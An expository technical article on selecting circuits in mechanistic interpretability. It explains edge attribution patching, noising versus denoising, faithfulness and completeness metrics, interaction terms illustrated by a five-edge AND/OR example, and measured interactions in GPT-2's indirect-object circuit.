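# Selecting circuits from individually scored edges when component effects interact

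## How edges are scored and what a circuit must do

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations in a neural network produce its behaviour. The goal is to find a small part of the network that can carry out one task on its own. Most methods score each connection, or edge, separately and then keep a set of high-scoring edges. But a circuit is judged by what its edges do together, and removing several edges at once often has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

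### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector, whose running value is called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks make these additions. An attention head gathers information from the current and earlier token positions and writes it to the current one. An MLP block (a small feedforward network) applies a nonlinear function to the vector at a single position. Finally, a linear map turns the last vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

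Because components only add to the residual stream, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this to represent the model as a directed graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the logits. An edge from u to v represents the term that u adds to v's input. Every node has an edge to every later node, however many layers away, so the number of edges is large.

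Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP block. Hanna and colleagues give its edge count as 32,491. Each earlier node has three edges to a head, one each for the head's query, key and value. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. A head in the first layer has one earlier node, the embeddings, and each further layer adds 13 more. Over all 12 layers, that makes 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges run into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits, which gives the reported total.

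This count combines all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) separates them, and its graphs for short prompts have about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and over 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

### Replacing activations

Researchers test whether an edge matters by replacing what it carries and watching the output. The usual test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences with two names in them. In one example, Mary and John go to the store and the sentence stops at "John gave a drink to", which should be followed by "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

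The clean run uses such a sentence as the prompt, and the corrupted run uses a near-copy that lacks the information the task needs. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

Noising and denoising are two ways to mix the clean and corrupted runs. Noising takes the clean run and gives one part its corrupted value, and the noising effect is the resulting drop in the metric. Denoising takes the corrupted run and gives one part its clean value, and the denoising effect is the resulting gain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores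 the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still produces it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express this as an equation in which a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term. The interaction term measures how much the component's contribution depends on whether the rest of the model is in its clean or corrupted state. How much this matters varies a lot with the prompts. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the corruption only switches a word between singular and plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by either effect gives almost the same order (rank correlation 0.996). On a task about completing a range of years, the correlation falls to 0.51. Circuit discovery normally uses noising, so its scores include the interaction.

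The crudest choice of replacement value for an activation is zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead replaced the activation with its mean over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps the grammar.

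Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer activations from one specific corrupted prompt, because these isolate a single difference. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country someone leads will pick out components that track the person but miss those that only register that the answer should be a country. The task may therefore still need an edge that scores zero, since a zero score means only that the edge carries nothing that differs between the two prompts, or that the difference has no effect on the output.

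### Estimating every edge at once

Measuring an edge's noising effect exactly takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per edge. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), that is manageable for GPT-2's 32,491 edges but not for the roughly one million in larger models. Edge attribution patching replaces these measurements with first-order estimates. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested it against exact methods in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

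Write m for the task metric, z(u) for node u's output in the clean run and z′(u) for its output in the corrupted run. Corrupting the edge from u to v shifts v's input by z′(u) − z(u) and leaves the other inputs to v alone. Let g(v) be the gradient of m with respect to v's input, taken at the clean run. A Taylor expansion cut off after the linear term then gives

m(edge corrupted) ≈ m(clean) + (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v).

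The edge score is the estimated loss, so that a positive number marks an edge that supports the task:

a(u→v) = (z(u) − z′(u)) · g(v).

In practice one averages this over many pairs of prompts.

Three passes per prompt pair are enough to score every edge in the graph. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives z′(u) for every node, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives z(u). One backward pass then gives the gradient g(v) at every node's input. Since v's input is a sum, nudging one term has the same effect as nudging the total, so all edges into v share the same g(v). In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes send edges and 445 separate inputs receive them. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the product of a term from the sending node and a term from the receiving input.

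Syed and colleagues compared the estimate with exact patching on a small model that completes Python docstrings. The match was weak (R² of 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the exact values. For the worst outliers, the metric curves as the activation moves from clean to corrupted, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overshoots.

A flat gradient causes the opposite error, because an edge can score near zero even though corrupting it changes the output. With some metrics, this happens to every edge. KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from the clean one, so it is at its minimum in the clean run, where its gradient and therefore every score is zero. Hanna and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts (integrated gradients). Even so, on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues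 tried, the plain estimates were better than a slower method based on exact patching at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

### What a circuit must do

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, divide the work of finding a circuit into scoring the edges and selecting which ones to include, and point out that most research has gone into scoring. Researchers have mostly selected edges by keeping the k highest-scoring ones, where k is the edge budget, or by building up the circuit greedily.

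To test the chosen set C, one runs the clean prompt with every edge outside C corrupted. Each node then receives current outputs along circuit edges and stored corrupted outputs along all the others. The "current" outputs may themselves be partly corrupted, since the nodes that produce them also receive mixed inputs. Write m(C) for the metric in this run, m(E) for the intact model with its full edge set E, and m(∅) for the model with every edge corrupted. Faithfulness, in the form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for their interpretability benchmark, is

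f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(E) − m(∅)).

The score equals 0 when the circuit recovers none of the model's performance and 1 when it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues, who worked with attention heads and mean replacement, instead used the difference between m(E) and m(C). For their 26-head IOI circuit, this difference was 0.46 against the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

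Faithfulness has an obvious blind spot, which they illustrate with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. One of the two alone is perfectly faithful, and half of the mechanism is missing. Their completeness criterion catches this. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should leave the two performing alike:

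|m(C∖K) − m(E∖K)| should be small.

Let K be the entire first circuit. Removing K leaves nothing of C, but the model can still use the second circuit, so the gap is large.

Checking every K is impractical because 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, but when they searched greedily for bad cases, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit, one of the most carefully studied in the field, is therefore faithful but fails the completeness test on subsets found by greedy search.

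Their remaining criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component v, there must be some set K such that |m(C∖(K∪{v})) − m(C∖K)|, the effect of removing v after K, is large. K is removed first because a backup head can look useless until the heads it covers for are removed. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, though for some the change was only around 1% of the original logit difference.

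Both criteria require a search over subsets. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness alone, at many circuit sizes. With f(p) for the faithfulness of the circuit that a method picks when it may keep a proportion p of the edges, they define

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(p) dp  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(p)| dp.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and lower is better. The benchmark approximates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

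A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR can exceed 1 because some edges push towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can show a larger logit difference than the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a best CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2. CMD counts this excess as error, so the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, as Nikankin and colleagues explain.

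Large circuits also account for most of both areas, because the size axis is linear. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a random ordering of edges gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because its curve has to rise from 0 to 1 between the last two sizes, half the model and the full model.

### The additive assumption

Let D(A) be the loss in task performance when the edges in a set A are corrupted together and all others stay intact:

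D(A) = m(E) − m(E∖A).

For a single edge, D({e}) is the exact noising effect, and the score a(e) is an estimate of it. Faithfulness can be rewritten in the same terms, as f(C) = 1 − D(E∖C)/D(E). A circuit is faithful, then, when removing everything else at once costs little. In GPT-2 small with a budget of a few hundred edges, that is the joint effect of more than 30,000 edges, and nobody has measured it at the scoring stage. Selection by score bridges the gap with an assumption:

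D(A) = Σ a(e), summed over the edges e in A, for every set A.

If this were true, selection would be trivial. The k highest-scoring edges would form the most faithful circuit of size k in the sense that CPR rewards, if we ignore the requirement that the edges connect.

The assumption that effects add up also implies that D(E) equals D(C) + D(E∖C). Faithfulness would then equal D(C)/D(E), the share of the total loss that comes from removing the circuit itself. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call this share "kill" and measured both it and faithfulness, using attention heads as the units. They compared two discovery methods over fifteen combinations of model and task. One method led on faithfulness in eight, and the other led on kill in twelve. If effects added up, the same method would have led on both measures every time.

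The size of the error has an exact expression. For two edges, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction as the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

I(e₁, e₂) = D({e₁, e₂}) − D({e₁}) − D({e₂}).

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove the general version for components, and the same algebra works for edges. D(A) is the sum of the single effects of A's members plus one interaction term for every subset of A with two or more members. Ten edges have ten single effects and 1,013 interaction terms, and the additive assumption sets every interaction term to zero.

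Better gradients bring a(e) closer to D({e}) but do not account for interactions between edges. On IOI in the small model Qwen-2.5, Mueller and colleagues got a CMD of 0.49 from exact patching of each edge and 0.15 from the gradient estimate, so the exact scores gave worse circuits. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because exact patching is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They name the smaller sample as a possible cause, alongside the neglect of joint effects.

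*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* distinguishes two ways that edges interact. When two edges lie on the same path, corrupting the later one can overwrite the earlier one's change. If a signal reaches the output only through e₁ and then e₂, cutting either edge loses the whole signal and cutting both loses no more, so adding their scores counts the loss twice. This happens even in a linear network. Edges on parallel paths can also interact through nonlinear steps later in the network.

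Summing the effects of removing components individually can also underestimate the effect of removing them together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed eleven of GPT-2 small's name-moving heads, including backups. The heads' individual effects summed to a drop of 0.67 in the model's margin on IOI, but removing them together reduced it by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the sum was close to the joint effect.

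## A five-edge example in which adding up scores fails

Five edges are enough to break the additive assumption. Let each edge be on (1) if it carries its clean value and off (0) if it carries its corrupted value, and let the task metric be

m = (A1 AND A2) + 3(A3 OR A4) + 0.5 A5.

The AND term equals 1 only if both its edges are on, while the OR term equals 1 if at least one of its edges is on. The output is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 with every edge on and 0 with every edge off, so a circuit's faithfulness is its output divided by 4.5. The edge budget is three.

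### Choosing three edges

Switching off A1 alone removes the AND term, so its noising score is 1, and the same goes for A2. Switching off A3 alone leaves the output unchanged because A4 keeps the OR term at 3, and vice versa. A5 adds 0.5 regardless of the other edges. The noising scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, so top-k selection keeps A1, A2 and A5. That circuit outputs 1.5, a faithfulness of 0.33, which is the lowest of the ten possible three-edge circuits. The best choice is A1, A2 and either A3 or A4, which outputs 4, a faithfulness of 0.89. The noising scores are exact, so better gradient estimates would not help.

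Denoising starts with every edge off and scores each edge by switching it on alone. A3 and A4 now score 3 each, A5 scores 0.5, and A1 and A2 score 0 because neither has any effect without the other. Keeping the top three gives A3, A4 and A5, with an output of 3.5. Including both A3 and A4 wastes one of the three places, because either OR edge alone contributes the full 3.

Adding edges greedily and measuring again after each addition does not fix the problem. The search first picks A3 or A4, which gives an output of 3, and then A5, which raises it to 3.5. Every remaining edge then adds 0, because the other OR edge is redundant and A1 and A2 have no effect without each other. The search stops at 3.5 without testing A1 and A2 together, which would have added 1.

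Removing edges does better here. The search starts with all five edges, visits them in order, and permanently removes any edge whose removal lowers the output by less than 0.6. Removing A1 or A2 would lower the output by 1, so both stay. Removing A3 doesn't change the output, so the search removes it. A4 is then the only support for the OR term, so removing it would lower the output by 3, and it stays. Removing A5 lowers the output by 0.5, so the search removes it too. The result is A1, A2 and A4, with an output of 4. A different order can only change which OR edge survives, but the threshold matters more. With a threshold below 0.5, A5 stays and the circuit is over budget. With a threshold between 1 and 3, the search removes A1, then removes A2 with no further drop in output, and ends with a single OR edge. A later section covers when greedy removal comes with a guarantee.

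No fixed ranking of these five edges, however it is computed, gives the best circuit at both two and three edges. The best two-edge circuit is one OR edge plus A5, for 3.5. The best three-edge circuit excludes A5, and the best four-edge circuit includes it again, for the full 4.5. A fixed ranking cannot produce this sequence because each larger circuit it gives contains all the smaller ones. CPR and CMD compare circuits across many sizes, and a method that ranks the edges once cannot be optimal at all of them in this example.

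### The exact expansion

In symbols, the expansion of D(A) into single effects and interactions is

D(A) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty T ⊆ A,

where I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) D(R), summed over all R ⊆ T.

For a single edge, I is just its noising effect, and for two edges it is the pairwise interaction from the previous section. For three edges it is

I({1,2,3}) = D({1,2,3}) − D({1,2}) − D({1,3}) − D({2,3}) + D({1}) + D({2}) + D({3}),

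which is whatever the single effects and pairwise interactions leave unexplained.

The proof that Vaidyanathan and colleagues give for components uses only counting. When the second formula is substituted into the first, each D(R) appears once for every set between R and A. If A has n more edges than R, "n choose j" of these sets have j more edges than R, and their signs alternate with j. The total coefficient of D(R) is therefore (1 − 1)ⁿ, which is 0 unless n = 0, so only D(A) remains.

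John Harsanyi introduced the terms I(T) in game theory in 1963 to divide a coalition's winnings among its subgroups. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) applies these "Harsanyi dividends" to a network's input variables instead of its edges. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) includes a proof that the dividends reproduce the network's output for all 2ⁿ ways of masking n inputs.

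In the five-edge example, corrupting A1 and A2 together costs 1, the same as corrupting either alone, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Corrupting A3 and A4 together costs 3, and corrupting either alone costs nothing, so their interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = +3. All other interactions are zero because the output is a sum of three separate parts. Writing aᵢ = 1 if A contains edge i, and 0 otherwise,

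D(A) = a₁ + a₂ + 0.5a₅ − a₁a₂ + 3a₃a₄.

With all five edges corrupted, the scores add up to 2.5, the AND pair's interaction subtracts 1 and the OR pair's adds 3, which gives the correct total of 4.5. The formula also shows why top-k is wrong to discard A3 and A4. Their scores add up to 0, but discarding both edges loses 3, all from the interaction term.

The signs of the interactions depend on the direction of measurement. If we start with every edge off and measure the gain from switching edges on, the AND pair has an interaction of +1 and the OR pair has an interaction of −3. A negative interaction therefore means redundancy when edges are switched on and mutual dependence when they are switched off.

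Five edges have 31 non-empty subsets, so the expansion has as many terms as there are joint effects to explain. It is true by definition, and it saves work only when most terms are zero, as 26 of them are here. Even an expansion that stopped at pairs would include about 528 million interactions for GPT-2 small's edges, and pairs may not be enough. In an OR of three edges, removing any one or two causes no loss, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, and the three-way term accounts for the entire loss from removing all three.

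### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build a general account of circuits from the same ingredients. They sort the edges entering a component by how that component's effect on the output responds to their removal:

- In an AND gate, removing any one edge nearly eliminates the effect.
- In an OR gate, the effect survives as long as one edge remains.
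- In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes its own share.

Noising finds every AND edge but can miss OR edges, and denoising does the reverse, as Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out. Chen and colleagues add that both directions find every ADDER edge, so they label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In the five-edge example, the top three edges are {A1, A2, A5} under noising and {A3, A4, A5} under denoising, and this rule labels all five edges correctly.

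Faithfulness and completeness then require different edges. The smallest fully faithful circuit has every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit has every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. In the example, A1, A2, A3 and A5 reproduce the full output of 4.5. Removing A1, A3, A4 and A5 reduces the model's output to 0, but those four edges alone output only 3.5.

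"Complete" has a weaker meaning here than in Wang and colleagues' criterion. Chen and colleagues remove the circuit once and check how badly the rest of the model performs, which is close to the "kill" measure in *Slaying the Hydra*. Wang and colleagues' stricter test covers every subset of the circuit, and only the full set of five edges passes it exactly. Chen and colleagues prefer the single removal because sampling subsets is noisy. For one method, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.6 with five sampled subsets and 0.6 with thirty, compared with 0.13 for the single removal. They acknowledge that the two measures are not interchangeable.

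The free choice within each OR gate also means that a task can have several equally good circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a version of this for transformers, assuming that edge effects are locally linear. If two edge sets overlap little and their contributions to the output differ by less than half the margin by which the model prefers the right answer, then both give circuits with the model's full accuracy. The theorem assumes that such redundant edge sets exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

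### What each family of methods finds

The account leads to predictions about three families of discovery methods. Chen and colleagues use ACDC to represent greedy search, edge attribution patching to represent linear estimation, and Edge Pruning to represent differentiable masks. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), removes edges one at a time, much as above. Differentiable masks use gradient descent to learn how much of each edge to keep.

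| Direction | Family | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy search | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Noising | Linear estimation | all | none | all | no | no |
| Noising | Differentiable mask | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Denoising | Greedy search | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Denoising | Linear estimation | none | all | all | no | no |
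| Denoising | Differentiable mask | some | all | all | no | yes |

Linear estimation does worst because it scores each edge with all the others in place, so neither OR edge appears to matter. Greedy search keeps one OR edge because removing the first makes the second necessary. A mask also keeps one, since the circuit needs it to be faithful and the penalty on circuit size favors dropping the other. Which edge is kept depends on the search order or the mask's starting values.

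Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. If x is the sum of the head outputs, ReLU(x − 1) implements AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) implements OR, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 2, with both heads on, the AND function has slope 1 and the OR function has slope 0, so a gradient taken at that point cannot detect the OR inputs. The ACDC paper had already reported a similar failure on a toy OR gate, where ACDC found one of the two inputs and a gradient-based method found neither. A mask-learning method found one, along with several components that did not belong.

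The "yes" entries under faithfulness assume a large enough budget and a suitable threshold. For instance, the greedy search in the five-edge example keeps only one edge when the threshold is above 1.

### Combining noising and denoising

To fix this, Chen and colleagues run each method in both directions and combine the results, which at most doubles the computation. The combined objective adds the distance between the circuit's output and the clean output under noising to the distance between its output and the corrupted output under denoising. ACDC then removes an edge if the sum of the two changes is below the threshold. For edge attribution patching, they add the two gradient estimates. With Edge Pruning, optimising both goals at once made the gradients interfere, so they learned two masks separately and averaged them.

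They tested this on GPT-2 small with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI, on completing a range of years, and on choosing between "themselves" and "herself". To measure completeness, they removed each circuit and checked how well the rest of the model did the task. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit. These are the IOI results for the 5,000-edge circuits:

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
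|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Edge attribution patching gains the most, as expected if it finds no OR edges with plain noising. Most of the improvement comes from denoising alone, but denoising alone did clearly worse on faithfulness than the two combined, which is the reason to keep noising.

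Combining the two directions also made the circuits more repeatable. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method from different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the average disagreement fell by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for edge attribution patching. This fits the idea that Edge Pruning and ACDC pick one OR edge arbitrarily, while edge attribution patching picks none, so its circuits vary less between seeds.

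Faithfulness improved for edge attribution patching but barely changed for the other two methods. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show the new circuits are better, and they call their contribution largely theoretical. The published version adds a small practical test in which they looked for the circuit behind a model's harmful responses and removed it. Accuracy at reproducing those responses fell from 92.74% to 31.44% with Edge Pruning, 29.17% with edge attribution patching, and 13.21% with the combined method.

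The five-edge example shows why completeness conflicts with a tight budget. Adding each edge's noising and denoising scores gives 1, 1, 3, 3 and 1 for A1 through A5. With a budget of three, the method selects A3 and A4, and A1, A2 and A5 tie for the last place. The output is 3.5 if A5 is chosen and 3 otherwise. Both are much better than the 1.5 from noising scores but fall short of 4, because the method uses one of its three places for a backup edge that a faithful circuit does not need.

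The possible gain also depends on whether the task has backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a backup circuit in four models. The researchers removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, reran edge attribution with integrated gradients on the remaining edges, and found almost nothing. They note that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many edges or needs a different objective. It could also miss a backup for a single step of the computation, because removing the circuit also removes the other steps that backup relies on.

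### Graded gates and matched cut-offs

Gates in a real model are not strictly on or off, though some come close. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of pairs of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, using KL divergence. An AND pair had an effect of 0.50 with both edges on and at most 0.04 with either one off. Turning off one edge reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.27 for an OR pair, and from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36 for an ADDER pair. Applying the formula for D to these figures gives interactions of −0.44 for the AND pair, +0.26 for the OR pair and +0.03 for the ADDER pair. These interactions agree with the gate labels partly because the labels already depend on single-edge effects.

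Backup is often only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. If the same holds in the five-edge example, A3 or A4 alone supplies 2.1 and the two together supply 3. Each now has a noising score of 0.9, and their interaction falls from 3 to 1.2. Top-k keeps A1, A2 and one OR edge, for an output of 3.1. The best circuit is now A3, A4 and A5, with an output of 3.5, so top-k's shortfall shrinks from 2.5 to 0.4. Denoising scores and greedy adding both choose this best circuit, while removal with a threshold of 0.6 keeps four edges and exceeds the budget, the reverse of the original example. The best circuit changes once the amount that one OR edge supplies alone falls below 2.5, so the original example shows what can go wrong when backup is near-perfect but is a poor guide to weaker backup.

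The labels are even less stable. In the graded version, the top three edges are A1, A2 and, say, A3 under noising, and A3, A4 and A5 under denoising. This makes A3 an ADDER edge and A4 an OR edge, although the two are interchangeable. A5, which simply adds 0.5, also becomes an OR edge. Even in the original version, taking three edges from noising and two from denoising mislabels A5 as an AND edge.

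Chen and colleagues recognise this problem. They kept the noising circuit at 100 edges, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges, and measured how far the labelled edges departed from the behaviour expected of their gates. A denoising circuit that was too small caused ADDER edges to be mislabelled as AND, and one that was too large caused them to be mislabelled as OR. The best ratios were between 1.03 and 1.12 noising edges per denoising edge, so they used equal numbers throughout. This minimises mislabelling on average but does not eliminate it, as the graded example shows. The labels also partly reflect how the discovery method selects edges, since on the same model and task ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning finds mostly ADDER edges.

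Some interactions fit none of the three gates. Chen and colleagues mention XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a toy network of XOR gates in which certain pairs of components cancel, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged. If both inputs of an XOR gate are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, changing either one alone flips the output, whichever run we start from. Under the labelling rule, both would count as ADDER edges, whose effects should add up, but changing both together has no effect.

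## Measured interactions in GPT-2's indirect object circuit

The five-edge example is artificial, so it cannot show how large interactions are in a trained model. The most detailed measurements come from the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Researchers know roughly what each important attention head does in this task, so they can compare a head's interactions with its role. The measurements are of whole heads, and only some of the findings apply to edges.

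### The circuit

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found does roughly this. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces only what a head sends directly to a chosen target. This separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. The 26 heads form seven groups:

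- Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
- Four induction heads use that copy to detect the repeat by another route.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They read the repeat signal and steer the name movers away from "John".
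- Three name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Two negative name movers also attend to names, but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.
- Eight backup name movers matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

The signal that a name has been repeated mostly encodes the name's position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Altering the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads.

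"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that the backup name movers were found by accident. Knocking out all three known name movers at once, to check whether any others had been missed, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model then revealed other heads writing the name to the output. The paper labels the eight with the largest direct effects as backups, although only four of these closely resemble name movers.

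### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They removed one attention layer at a time on factual prompts and measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the predicted word's score. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less.

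In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right word's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Across a million tokens in Pythia-1B, many heads showed partial repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction.

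Perhaps 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm rather than from any backup component. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a useful head tends to shrink the stream, so dividing by the smaller size amplifies what remains. No edge carries this compensation, so a circuit cannot include it by adding an edge.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the removed one in the intact model, and that removal merely releases this opposition. To test this, they varied the task signal in an important component gradually instead of deleting it. Let λ be 1 at the clean value and −1 at the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. A later component r then contributes

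E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is its baseline and γ_r is a fixed slope. A negative slope means that r counteracts the component upstream. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise, but Ahmad and colleagues found approximately straight lines.

Most of the evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of the 81 downstream units tested had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

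*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports mixed results in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the suppression from other heads fell almost to zero, which fits the idea of released opposition, but the net response of the backup heads grew. Which account is right matters little for choosing a circuit, because a component whose effect depends on another component's state interacts with that component either way.

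### One head, two effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these interactions head by head. Take a single head and call everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream "the rest". The head and the rest can each have their clean or corrupted values, which gives four runs. Write m(rest, head) for the metric, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

- noising effect = m(1, 1) − m(1, 0)
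- denoising effect = m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)
- interaction = m(1, 1) − m(1, 0) − m(0, 1) + m(0, 0).

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction. The interaction is measured as gains from the corrupted run, so its sign has the same meaning as when edges are switched on in the five-edge example. It is positive for dependence on the rest and negative for redundancy.

The interaction also has a geometric form. Let δ_h be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_r the change in the rest, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the metric. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_h and δ_r. The head's effect is the slope of Ψ added up along δ_h, and the interaction is how much that total changes as the rest moves along δ_r. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction gives

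interaction = δ_hᵀ H̄ δ_r,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. As a check, let Ψ(z) = z² and let the head and the rest each move z by 1, starting from 0. The four runs give 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the second derivative of z².

The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_h times the length of δ_r times the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if the head or the rest doesn't change, or if their effects on Ψ add, as they do when Ψ is linear on the parallelogram. The bound is more useful for explaining interactions than for estimating them, because finding the largest curvature in a real transformer would be difficult, while measuring a head's interaction directly takes only two runs per prompt pair beyond the clean and corrupted runs.

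As the bound suggests, noising and denoising rank heads similarly when the two prompts are close and differently when they are far apart:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | GPT-2 size | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word singular or plural | small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the same names, swapped | small | 0.919 |
| Range of years | a different starting year | small | 0.513 |
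| IOI | three unrelated names | small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | medium | 0.15 |
| Range of years | a different starting year | XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most informative because only the corruption differs between them. The important heads in the IOI circuit change rank between the two corruptions. A low correlation alone would not show this, because the statistic gives equal weight to the many heads with almost no effect.

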